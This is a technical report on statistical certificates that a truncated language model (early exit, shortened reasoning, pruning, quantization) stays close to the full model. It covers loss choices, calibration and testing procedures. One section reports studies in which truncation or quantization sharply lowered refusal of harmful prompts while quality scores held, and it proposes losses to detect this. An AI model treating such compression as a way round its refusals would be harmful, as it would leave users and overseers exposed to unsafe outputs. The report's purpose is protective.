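# Statistical guarantees that a model with truncated computation behaves like the full model

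## Cutting a model's computation short, and what a statistical guarantee is

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, running through many layers of processing for each piece. Reasoning models also write out their working, often at length, before they answer. On many inputs, some of this computation doesn't change the result, so engineers save time and money by stopping partway through the layers, ending the written reasoning early, or removing parts of the network.

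The *full model* runs all its layers, or finishes its reasoning. The *truncated model* is the same model without some of that computation. Its output is sometimes worse than the full model's, and whoever runs the service needs to know how often. Distribution-free risk control is a group of statistical methods for this purpose. They use a sample of test inputs to choose how much computation to cut, so that a stated measure of the difference from the full model stays below a chosen limit with a chosen confidence.

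### Stopping at an intermediate layer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of L layers. In a transformer, the most common design, each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and then a feedforward step, which transforms the result. Each step adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector changes incrementally and keeps the same number of entries throughout. After layer L, an output map converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those probabilities. The whole stack then runs again for the following token.

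Since the vector has the same size after every layer, one can apply an output map after layer 12 of 32 to get a prediction. This prediction is often the same as the final layer's. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) build on earlier findings of "saturation", where the top-ranked token stops changing after some layer. To see how much computation this could save, they stopped an eight-layer model at the earliest layer whose top choice matched the final layer's. The model summarized news articles about as well as the full model did, using an average of 1.53 layers per token. This method can't be used in practice, because identifying the earliest matching layer requires running the final layer.

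Newer models tend to leave less room for skipping layers. Schuster and colleagues trained with a loss at every layer, which pushes each layer to predict well by itself. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports best-case experiments on more recent models, applying each model's ordinary output map to its intermediate vectors. On the exam-style benchmark MMLU, with an accuracy loss of at most 5%, Meta's Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its layers and Llama 3 8B only 0.18%. OpenAI's open-weight 20B model is an exception, at 7.26%. In most of the newer models, though, the intermediate vectors resemble the final one only near the last layer.

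To judge whether the prediction has settled, a working system computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 at each possible exit. Schuster and colleagues tried the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the similarity between the current vector and the previous layer's, and the output of a small classifier trained to predict agreement with the final layer. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, state the general rule that the model exits at the first layer whose score is at least λ, the *exit threshold*, and runs every layer if none reaches it. Suppose the scores after layers 8, 16 and 24 of a 32-layer model are 0.41, 0.77 and 0.93. A threshold of 0.7 stops the model at layer 16, 0.9 stops it at layer 24, and 0.95 runs all 32 layers. Lower thresholds save more computation but, on average over inputs, reduce quality more.

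In text generation, attention at layer 20 needs the layer-19 vectors of all earlier tokens, but a token that exited at layer 8 has none. Schuster and colleagues copy that token's layer-8 vector to the layers above. An early exit on one token therefore slightly changes the computation for every later token, so token-by-token agreement is a poor guide to whether whole outputs agree.

To find out how a confidence threshold affects a model's outputs, one has to run both the truncated and full versions on real inputs and compare the results. A threshold of 0.9 does not mean that early outputs match the full model's 90% of the time. Jazbec and colleagues point out that confidence scores in such networks can fluctuate from layer to layer and can differ greatly from actual accuracy.

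### Other ways to cut

A reasoning model can also be stopped partway through its *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before answering. One interrupts the model after some number of reasoning tokens, inserts the marker that closes the reasoning, and asks for the final answer. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, recorded such provisional answers on a school arithmetic problem. It asks how old the older of two people will be in ten years if their ages are now in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The correct answer is 109. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, reasoned for 1,060 tokens. After 0 and 128 tokens it answered 99, which is the older person's age today. It answered 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and 109 at 512 and both later checks. Stopping at 512 tokens would have saved about half the reasoning without changing the final answer, but stopping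 at any earlier check would have given a wrong answer.

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) call this decision conceptually identical to choosing an exit layer, and the term *early exit* covers both. The system computes its confidence score from the provisional answer and, as before, compares it with a threshold. The crudest version has no score and gives every question the same token budget, which serves as the threshold.

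Layer pruning permanently removes the same layers for every input. Someone has to choose how many layers to remove, and a sample of test inputs can inform that choice in the same way, even though pruning involves no confidence score. In speculative decoding, a small draft model generates most of the text and a large model checks it. If the large model replaces every token it would not have produced itself, the output matches the full model's and needs no statistical guarantee. If it also accepts tokens that are close to its own to save time, a threshold sets how close they must be, and Jazbec and colleagues apply risk control to that threshold too.

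### Risk and certificates

To certify a threshold, the user first needs a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the truncated output is on one input. The user decides in advance how to calculate it. Dong and colleagues set the loss to 1 when full reasoning answers a question correctly and the early exit does not, and to 0 otherwise. On the age problem, the loss is 1 if the model stops at 256 tokens and 0 if it stops at 512.

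The *risk* R(λ) of a threshold λ is the average loss over the input distribution, and the *tolerance* α is the highest risk the user accepts. Users can't measure the risk directly, because that would take an endless supply of inputs, but they can measure the average loss on a *calibration set* of n held-out inputs on which both the full and the truncated model have run.

Choosing the lowest threshold whose average loss on the calibration set is at most α is too optimistic. Suppose α is 5% and a threshold's true risk is 7%. A calibration set of 200 questions would have about 14 losses on average, but roughly one such set in six would have 10 or fewer, and the threshold would appear to pass. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one with too high a risk will pass by chance. Calibration algorithms therefore include a safety margin, which shrinks as n grows.

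No finite margin can rule out an unlucky calibration set. The *failure probability*, δ, is the chance that such a set leads to a threshold whose risk exceeds α. A *certificate* is the statement, made with confidence 1 − δ, that a given truncated model has risk at most α on inputs drawn the same way as the calibration set. If no threshold passes, the system needs a *fallback*, which is usually to run the full model. The system also runs the full model on any single input for which no exit is confident enough.

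### On average, or with high probability

Two different guarantees go by the name of risk control. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, define the stronger one. Write λ̂ for the threshold that the procedure selects, with a hat because it depends on which calibration set one happened to draw. The high-probability guarantee is

P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over draws of the calibration set. Take α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and imagine a hundred operators with the same model and the same kind of traffic, each collecting their own calibration set. On average, at most ten of them end up with a threshold whose true risk is above 5%. The tolerance is about inputs and the failure probability is about calibration sets, which makes it a mistake to read δ as the chance that a particular answer is wrong. The guarantee also puts no limit on how far above 5% the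 unlucky ten may be.

The weaker guarantee averages over the operators:

E[ R(λ̂) ] ≤ α.

Under this form of guarantee, one operator's risk can exceed α if other operators' risks are low enough to keep the average at or below α. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses this form for reasoning under a hard token limit. Its system withholds an answer when the answer's token probabilities indicate too much uncertainty, and the risk is the share of all questions on which it submits a wrong answer. That share is at most α when averaged over both calibration sets and new questions.

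The size of the gap depends on n, and conformal prediction gives exact figures for it. Conformal prediction, an older method related to risk control, outputs a set of candidate answers that should contain the right one a stated share of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) considers a target of 90%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the share that a calibrated system achieves typically lies between 88% and 92%. The average across systems is on target, so nearly half of them fall short. With 100 examples, the spread is about three times as wide.

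*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) obtains the stronger guarantee by running the same procedure at a stricter setting. The adjustment is small when n is large. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, the formula amounts to aiming for an error rate of about 8.8% to be 90% confident that the true rate is at most 10%. An operator who recalibrates every week on fresh data might reasonably settle for the average guarantee, since good and bad draws will offset each other over a year. Someone who calibrates once and keeps that threshold has only a single draw, so they need the high-probability guarantee.

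### What "distribution-free" assumes

"Distribution-free" means that the method makes no assumption about the shape of the input distribution. The method also assumes nothing about how the model works, and its guarantee holds at the actual sample size, not only in the limit of infinite data. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, but the threshold is then so high that the model rarely exits early and saves almost no computation.

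The guarantee still depends on the strong assumption that the calibration inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution. If a threshold was certified on exam questions, the guarantee does not cover customer emails. The model and its confidence score must also be fixed independently of the calibration set. If an operator tunes an exit classifier on the calibration inputs and then certifies a threshold on those same inputs, the guarantee no longer holds.

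"The same distribution" has two versions. In the usual one, inputs are drawn independently from the same source, so each gives no information about the others. The weaker version, *exchangeability*, requires only that all orderings of the combined calibration and later inputs be equally likely. Questions drawn at random from a finite pool without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what remains in the pool.

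Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the high-probability guarantee needs a stronger assumption, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove it for independent draws. For example, suppose an operator picks 100 questions at random from a pool of 101 for calibration, then serves the one left over. The leftover question is equally likely to be any of the 101, so the average guarantee holds. But the pool and the calibration set together determine the leftover question, which the system either handles or does not, so the risk given that calibration set is 0 or 1 and never close to α. The stronger guarantee relies on the fact that, with independent draws, a large calibration set has to resemble the source it came from.

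### From conformal prediction to reasoning models

Conformal prediction began with work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998 and by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders in 1999, with roots in the statistics of the 1940s. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021) applied it to early exit in *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*. They put small classifiers on the intermediate layers of a transformer and guaranteed, on average, a chosen rate of agreement with the full model on classification and regression tasks. Learn then Test, which first circulated the same year, treated the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests, so risk no longer had to move in only one direction as the threshold changed. In 2022, Confident Adaptive Language Modeling (CALM) used Learn then Test to connect token-by-token exits to a guarantee on the whole generated text. Wu, Zhou and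 colleagues (2025) extended the approach to reasoning models in *Thought calibration*, using the same tests to decide when to end a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Chen and Li followed in 2026.

Papers use different letters for the same quantities, which can mislead a reader who compares them. Learn then Test writes α for the tolerance and δ for the failure probability, while CALM and Thought calibration write δ for the tolerance and ε for the failure probability. A CALM result at δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 therefore has α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 in the notation of Learn then Test. The rest of this report uses the Learn then Test notation for every paper.

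| Work | Guarantee | Its letter for the tolerance (α) | Its letter for the failure probability (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, Confident Adaptive Transformers | average | ε | none |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, Learn then Test | high probability | α | δ |
| Schuster and colleagues, CALM | high probability | δ | ε |
| Jazbec and colleagues | both kinds | ε | δ |
| Wu and colleagues | high probability | δ | ε |
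| Dong and colleagues | high probability | α | δ |
| Chen and Li | average | α | none |

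## Deciding which behavior must be preserved

A certificate limits only the average loss, so it doesn't cover changes in behavior that the loss doesn't measure. Suppose a full model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The truncated model gets 60 of those 800 wrong but gets 50 of the other 200 right, so it scores 790. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, but 6% of the answers go from right to wrong, and at least 11% change. The share that change could be as high as 26%, because the two models may give different wrong answers to the 150 questions that both get wrong. If these shares held for all inputs and α were 5%, the truncated model would meet the limit if the loss measured the drop in accuracy, but not if it measured how many right answers became wrong or how many answers changed.

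### The losses in use

In the table, f is the full model's answer to an input, g is the truncated model's answer, and y is the correct answer. The full model assigns probabilities p to the possible answers, and the truncated model assigns q. D measures how different two texts are, E measures the error of an output against a reference answer, and both range from 0 to 1. B is the Brier score, defined below.

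| Loss | Value on one input | Needs correct answers? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 1 if g ≠ f, otherwise 0 | no | Schuster and colleagues, Confident Adaptive Transformers |
| Textual distance | D(g, f) | no | Schuster and colleagues, CALM |
| Increase in task error | max(0, E(g, y) − E(f, y)) | yes | Schuster and colleagues, CALM |
| Brier difference | B(q, y) − B(p, y) | yes, unless y is drawn from p | Jazbec and colleagues |
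| Lost-correct | 1 if f = y and g ≠ y, otherwise 0 | yes | Dong and colleagues |

Disagreement is the strictest of these for plain answers, since a changed answer counts as a loss of 1 even when it corrects a mistake. For numerical predictions, Confident Adaptive Transformers treats two answers as equal if they differ by no more than a set margin. If the two models agree on a share 1 − α of inputs, accuracy drops by at most α. Schuster and colleagues write that such agreement preserves at least a fraction 1 − α of the full model's performance, which is slightly too strong. If the full model is right 80% of the time and the two models disagree on 10% of inputs, all the disagreements could be on inputs the full model gets right. The truncated model's accuracy would then be 70%, below the 72% (nine-tenths of 80%) that their claim implies.

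Generated text rarely matches word for word, so CALM uses a graded distance. Schuster and colleagues give the example of "the concert was wonderful and long" and "the concert was long and wonderful". The sentences diverge at the fourth word, but a score that counts shared words regardless of order rates them as identical. Such a score would also rate a summary as very close to the same summary with the word "not" removed. Risk is an average over inputs, so the distance has to be computable on each input. Schuster and colleagues therefore replaced BLEU, the usual translation score, which is computed over a whole test set, with BLEURT, a learned score for individual sentences.

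With reference answers, one can measure the truncated model's error against them instead of its distance from the full model's output. One measure can increase while the other decreases. In one of CALM's news summaries, lowering the exit threshold moved the text further from the full model's summary but closer to the reference.

The Brier difference matters when something downstream depends on the model's confidence, for instance a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person. Jazbec and colleagues compare the whole set of probabilities, using

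B(p, y) = Σₖ (pₖ − 1[k = y])²,

where pₖ is the probability of answer k, and 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Say there are two possible answers, and the full model gives the correct one 95% while the truncated model gives it 55%. Both choose the same answer, so disagreement and lost-correct are 0. The Brier scores are 0.005 and 0.405, a loss of 0.40.

When there are no labels, Jazbec and colleagues draw y at random from the full model's probabilities. The average loss over those draws is Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)², which is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. In the example it is 0.32.

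### Lost answers and lost accuracy

Lost-correct risk puts a ceiling on the drop in accuracy. Each model's accuracy has two parts:

accuracy of full model = P(both right) + P(only full model right)

accuracy of truncated model = P(both right) + P(only truncated model right)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

drop in accuracy = P(only full model right) − P(only truncated model right) ≤ lost-correct risk.

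In the opening example this is 6% − 5% = 1%. A certificate that lost-correct risk is at most 5% therefore also certifies that accuracy falls by at most 5 points. But a small drop in accuracy does not imply a small lost-correct risk. Dong and colleagues tested AdaptThink-7B, a reasoning model that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason less. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, its accuracy was 56.7%, against 57.7% for the model it came from, but it lost 9.5% of the questions, so it must have gained about 8.5%. On school arithmetic, its accuracy rose by 1.4 points even though it lost 4.5% of the questions.

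Dong and colleagues chose this loss because it isolates the effect of stopping. A question that full reasoning gets wrong never counts as a loss, however early the model stops. Lost-correct risk is a share of all questions, so on a test where the full model gets only 40% right, a tolerance of 5% allows early stopping to lose one in eight of those right answers.

### Whether improvements count

CALM sets negative differences in task error to zero, which is called clipping. If E is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the clipped loss equals the lost-correct loss, and the average unclipped loss is the drop in accuracy. In the opening example, the clipped risk is 6% and the unclipped risk is 1%.

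"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" (CALM) describes clipping as conservative, which is true if only total accuracy matters. Clipping is the right choice if one customer's newly right answer shouldn't cancel out another customer's newly wrong one. CALM used clipping for a technical reason, because its statistical test requires losses between 0 and 1.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, satisfy the same requirement without discarding anything. Improvements matter in their setting, where the comparison is with the model's answer when it has no supplied context. If the loss L lies between a and b, they rescale the loss and the tolerance together:

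L′ = (L − a) / (b − a) and α′ = (α − a) / (b − a).

The average of L′ is at most α′ exactly when the average of L is at most α, because the same linear map acts on both. With a = −1 and b = 1, an improvement becomes 0, a tie becomes 0.5 and a lost answer becomes 1. The average in the opening example becomes 0.505, and a tolerance of 5% becomes 0.525.

Rescaling loosens the guarantee by an amount that depends on the size of the calibration set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, requires a margin proportional to the range of the loss. With 1,000 questions, δ = 0.05 and a single threshold to test, the margin is 3.9 points for the clipped loss and 7.7 for the unclipped one. If the opening example were a calibration set, the guarantee would limit the accuracy drop to 9.9 points with clipping and 8.7 without. Dong and colleagues use an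 exact test for losses that are always 0 or 1, which lowers the clipped bound to about 7.4 points, so here clipping would give the better guarantee even for accuracy. With 10,000 questions in the same proportions, the unclipped bound falls to 3.4 points, while the clipped one can't go below 6.

Jazbec and colleagues allow negative losses by using a different bound, which adapts to the spread of the data. This bound would need a much smaller margin here because most of the losses are 0.

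### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Most of the evidence on changed answers comes from quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A quantized model still runs every layer, but it raises the same question of which behavior must be preserved. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a "flip". Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They also truncated Llama 2 13B by removing its last layers. Accuracy barely changed at first, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed.

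Gains nearly cancel losses, even though a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question has only about one chance in three of producing the right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's two most probable options, which tends to be small when the model is wrong, making wrong answers easier to change. With one 4-bit method, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

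*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) gives more recent counts, based on 31,275 questions, for two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose one option from a fixed set. The shares below are for the 27B model and follow from those counts.

| Format | Drop in accuracy (points) | Lost-correct | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 0.07 | 0.40% | 0.84% |
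| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.11 | 0.77% | 1.66% |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 0.02 | 1.39% | 3.20% |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 0.65 | 2.44% | 4.80% |

Q4_K_M is the most accurate of the four formats, with only six fewer correct answers than the original model. However, it got 436 questions wrong that the original got right, more than either 8-bit format did, and the total barely changed because it also got 430 questions right that the original got wrong.

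In the smaller 9B model, the changes were concentrated on questions where the original was less confident. The original was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and these accounted for 86% of the answers NVFP4 changed and all of those Q8_0 changed. This is encouraging for methods that stop only when confidence is high, but NVFP4 also changed 11 answers on which the original was at least 90% confident.

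The same pattern appears in reward models, which score other models' outputs during training. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a quantized 3B reward model reversed 2.68% of its judgments while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points.

### Refusals and other behavior outside the loss

How often a model refuses harmful requests can change a lot even when its general quality holds. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while text quality fell by no more than 2 points or even improved. In the worst case, a 1B Llama 3.2 model's refusal rate dropped by 68 points while its similarity score against reference texts rose by 8.5, so the model would have passed a certificate based on that score. The models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters,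 and a language model judged the refusals. A second, stronger judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of the items, and all nine cases remained under its judgments.

Removing computation can weaken a model's ability to refuse prompts. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) studies pruning that selects the parts to skip while the model runs. When an existing method pruned 30% of Llama 2 7B Chat, the model failed to refuse 35.3% of the prompts it should have refused. A variant that spares the circuits most involved in refusal reduced this to 21.6%.

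Early exits are a particular concern because refusals may form late. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on harmful inputs, one model's intermediate vectors gave refusal words a probability of 0.05% at layer 12, 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% by layer 37. If other models show the same pattern, an exit at layer 12 would almost never produce a refusal, even when the model was very confident in its next word.

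Summary scores can hide this kind of damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their safety score averages how often a model refuses unsafe prompts and how often it answers harmless ones, so a model that never refuses anything scores 50%. After losing two of its 16 layers, Llama 3.2 1B kept 75% of its original score but only 39% of its original margin above 50%. It also kept 43% of its ability to follow formatting instructions and lost all of its ability to call software functions correctly, so a certificate for one skill is poor evidence about another.

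An operator who needs refusals preserved can define a loss for them by analogy with lost-correct: 1 if the full model refuses a harmful request and the truncated model complies, and 0 otherwise. The calibration set then has to consist of harmful requests. It needs no reference answers, but someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. If a model decides, the certificate covers refusals as judged by that model. Unnecessary refusals of harmless requests need a separate loss. A loss on final answers also doesn't protect the written reasoning, which matters if overseers rely on it.

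### When the full model disagrees with itself

Services usually sample each token at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs of the full model on the same input can differ. Suppose the full model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Two independent runs then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If every question were like this, an exact copy of the full model would fail a 5% limit on disagreement. Lost-correct risk has the same problem, because if A is right, the first run is right and the second wrong 9% of the time, although accuracy has not changed.

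The obvious baseline is therefore the rate at which the full model disagrees with a second run of itself. Simply subtracting it can mislead, though. A truncated model that always answers A disagrees with a full run only 10% of the time, which is 8 points below the baseline, even though it has stopped giving B altogether. Running the truncated model twice as well fixes this. Take twice the disagreement between the models, then subtract each model's disagreement with itself:

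2 × 0.10 − 0.18 − 0 = 0.02.

For independent runs, this quantity equals Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)², the same distance the label-free Brier loss measures on average. It can be negative on a single input, so clipping would distort it, but rescaling would not.

Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the early and full answers from a single sampled chain of thought and choosing the most probable token at each step of both answers. Full reasoning therefore has zero loss by construction, and the risk is an average over both questions and chains of thought. That average carries over to a live service, even though individual stopping points often change. When they generated new reasoning in a serving engine, a learned stopping rule stopped at the predicted point in only 53–58% of requests, but the overall share of early stops was within 5 percentage points of the prediction. Their AdaptThink comparison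 doesn't pair answers this way, because each model generates its own reasoning, so some of the 9.5% would probably also appear between two runs of the original model.

Always choosing the most probable output removes the randomness of sampling, but decisions can still differ between runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the same 2,400 decisions while varying the serving software, the number of requests processed together and the low-level code. They also restarted servers with identical settings. These changes altered between 0 and 0.92% of decisions. For the 27B model in NVFP4 format, one restart changed 22 decisions, nearly as many as the 25 that Q8_0 quantization changed. A third start differed from the second on only 4 decisions but from the first on 22, so a single repeat can badly understate the noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend comparing models on the same serving software,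 restarting more than once and reporting the largest difference.

The variation an operator already accepts can also help set how closely a truncated model must match the full one. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), 8-bit versions of image classifiers that kept their accuracy changed 2.4–4.1% of decisions. Two 8-bit versions of the same classifier, prepared with different samples of 256 inputs, disagreed about as often. An operator who would willingly replace one of those versions with the other has little reason to demand closer agreement from a truncated model.

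## Choosing a cutoff that the data can certify

Once the loss is settled, the operator runs the full model on every calibration input, works out where each candidate threshold would have stopped it, and counts the losses. Suppose there are n = 100 calibration inputs, every loss is 0 or 1, and both the tolerance α and the failure probability δ are 5%. The counts might look like this:

| Exit threshold | Losses in 100 inputs |
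|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 |

The average loss at 0.75 is exactly 5%, so an operator who relied only on the averages would choose that threshold. Conformal risk control gives 0.80. Upper confidence bounds and Learn then Test, which provide the stronger high-probability guarantee, both give 0.90.

### Why the lowest passing threshold is too low

The rule that Jazbec and colleagues call "naive" picks the smallest λ with R̂(λ) ≤ α, where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set. This rule leaves no safety margin. With α = 5% and 100 calibration inputs, a threshold whose true risk is 8% meets this condition in 18% of calibration sets.

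If the losses at 20 such thresholds were independent, at least one threshold would pass in 98% of calibration sets. In practice, thresholds share many of their losses, since a model that gets a question wrong at 0.80 often gets it wrong at 0.75 too. The chance that at least one passes is therefore usually lower, but nobody knows in advance how much lower, so a guarantee can't rely on the reduction.

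### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct the naive rule by adding one imaginary input with the worst possible loss, B:

λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (n·R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With losses of 0 or 1, B is 1 and the left side is (losses + 1) / (n + 1). When n is 100, four losses give 5/101, or 4.95%, which passes, but five give 5.94%, which fails. If no threshold passes, the rule uses the highest one, which here means running the full model.

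This gives the average guarantee. The proof compares λ̂ with a threshold that nobody can compute.

1. Add the future input to the calibration set, making n + 1 inputs, and let λ* be the lowest threshold whose average loss over all of them is at most α.
2. The future input's loss is at most B, so any threshold that passes the formula also has an average of at most α over the n + 1 inputs. Therefore λ̂ is at least as high as λ*.
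3. The value of λ* doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Under exchangeability, the future input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ* is the average over all of them, which is at most α.
4. If raising the threshold never increases the loss on any input, the future input's loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ*, so its expected loss at λ̂ is also at most α.

The method uses most of the tolerance. The expected risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) when inputs are independent, losses are never negative, and the probability that an input's loss drops abruptly at any particular threshold is zero. In the example, the expected risk would be between 3% and 5%.

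For one operator with one calibration set, though, four losses in 100 are weak evidence that the risk is below 5%, because a true risk of 8.9% would produce four or fewer losses about one time in twenty.

### Upper confidence bounds

To get a guarantee for a single calibration set, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, replace the average loss with an upper confidence bound. This is a number R̂⁺(λ), computed from the calibration losses, that is at least as large as the true risk with probability 1 − δ. The rule is

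λ̂ = the smallest λ for which R̂⁺(λ′) < α at every λ′ ≥ λ.

The probability of choosing an unsafe threshold is at most δ, even though the rule checks many bounds and each can be wrong with probability δ. Take a finite list of thresholds and let λᵤ be the highest one whose risk exceeds α. The rule can choose λᵤ or any other unsafe threshold only if the bound at λᵤ is below α, and therefore below the true risk there. This happens with probability at most δ. If the bound at λᵤ is correct, the rule won't choose an unsafe threshold even if all the other bounds are wrong.

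How much computation the rule can save depends on the bound. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for losses between 0 and 1 gives

R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 100 and δ = 5%, the added margin is 12.2 percentage points. Even a threshold with no losses has a bound of 12.2%, so this method certifies nothing. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 600 inputs with no losses. The formula requires so many inputs because it covers losses that vary as much as possible, like fair coin flips, but losses that occur 5% of the time vary much less.

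When each loss is 0 or 1, the number of losses at a given threshold follows a binomial distribution, so the bound can be computed exactly. It is the highest risk at which a count as low as the observed one would have probability at least δ. The bound is 4.7% for one loss in 100 and 6.2% for two, so the operator can certify a threshold of 0.90 but not 0.85. Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact bound for such losses.

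Graded losses, such as the textual distances in CALM, need a different bound. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound combines a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality with a result by Bentkus, which multiplies the binomial probability by e ≈ 2.72 so that it holds for any loss between 0 and 1. Using this bound on losses that are only 0 or 1 wastes data. In the example, it would allow no losses, while the exact bound allows one.

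For graded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which becomes tighter when the losses vary little. To test a claimed risk R, a hypothetical gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that losses will be lower than R. After each calibration input, the stake is multiplied by 1 − ν(L − R), where L is the loss on that input and ν is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier losses. If the true risk is R or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a δ chance of ever exceeding 1/δ. A stake above 1/δ is therefore good evidence that the true risk is below R. The upper bound is the lowest R that the gambler can rule out.

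### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues turn the same problem into hypothesis testing in *Learn then Test*. For each candidate λ, the hypothesis to reject is that the candidate is unsafe, R(λ) > α. The evidence against it is a p-value. With k losses in n inputs and losses of 0 or 1, Dong and colleagues compute

p = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ),

the probability that a candidate with risk exactly α would lose k or fewer inputs. For n = 100 and α = 5%, p is 0.006 with no losses, 0.037 with one and 0.118 with two. Only the first two are below δ = 0.05, so the test permits one loss, just as the exact upper bound does. The two methods are versions of the same calculation: p falls below δ exactly when the upper bound falls below α.

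Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by testing each of N candidates at level δ/N. With the five thresholds in the example, the level is 0.01, so only the 0.95 threshold passes. With 20 thresholds, the level is 0.0025, and 100 inputs are too few to certify any threshold, even with no losses.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The operator lists the candidates in order, usually from the highest threshold to the lowest, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the operator doesn't test the last two thresholds. The proof is the same as for upper confidence bounds. The procedure can't certify any unsafe candidate without certifying the first unsafe one in the order, and the probability of that is at most δ.

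This argument holds for any order fixed without the calibration data, even if the risk rises and falls along it. A bad order only reduces the computation saved. If the counts had been 0, 2, 1 and 1, testing would have stopped at the second threshold, and the last two would not have been tested even though either would have passed alone. Learn then Test can reduce this problem by starting at several points in the list and dividing δ among them. A more general version arranges the candidates in a graph and passes each certified candidate's error budget to its neighbors.

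With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified candidates are simultaneously safe. The operator can therefore choose any of them, even by reusing the calibration data. Dong and colleagues deploy the certified candidate that uses the least computation on average on the calibration questions.

Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once. Suppose a threshold must keep lost-correct risk below 5% and lost refusals, measured on a separate set of harmful requests, below 1%. The operator computes a p-value for each limit and uses the larger one. If the threshold breaks either limit, the p-value for that limit is unlikely to be small, and the larger of the two is no more likely to be small, so the operator doesn't need to divide δ between the limits.

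### Several families of candidates, and the fallback

Sometimes the candidates don't form one natural sequence. Dong and colleagues compare fixed token budgets, ordered from long to short, with a learned stopping rule, whose thresholds are ordered from high to low. They treat these as two families and test each in its own sequence at level δ/2. With m families the level is δ/m, which keeps the total chance of certifying an unsafe candidate at or below δ.

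With 100 inputs, one loss has a p-value of 0.037, which passes at 0.05 but fails at 0.025, so adding a second family lowers the permitted number of losses from one to zero. Dong and colleagues were in nearly this situation with 99 calibration questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved 19.2% of tokens when they certified it alone, but the saving fell to 7.6% when they certified both families and chose the candidate that used fewer tokens. On MMLU-Pro, with 500 calibration questions, the same model saved 33.4% with fixed budgets alone and 32.6% with both families.

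Dong and colleagues add full reasoning to the certified candidates. It needs no test because its loss is zero by definition. If no certified candidate uses less computation, the system uses the full model. Jazbec and colleagues do the same by setting the threshold to 1 when no candidate passes. This fallback is safe because the loss measures damage relative to the full model. If the loss were the plain error rate and the full model were wrong 10% of the time, falling back to it would not satisfy a 5% limit. The system would have to withhold some answers or leave the request uncertified.

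### How many inputs a certificate takes

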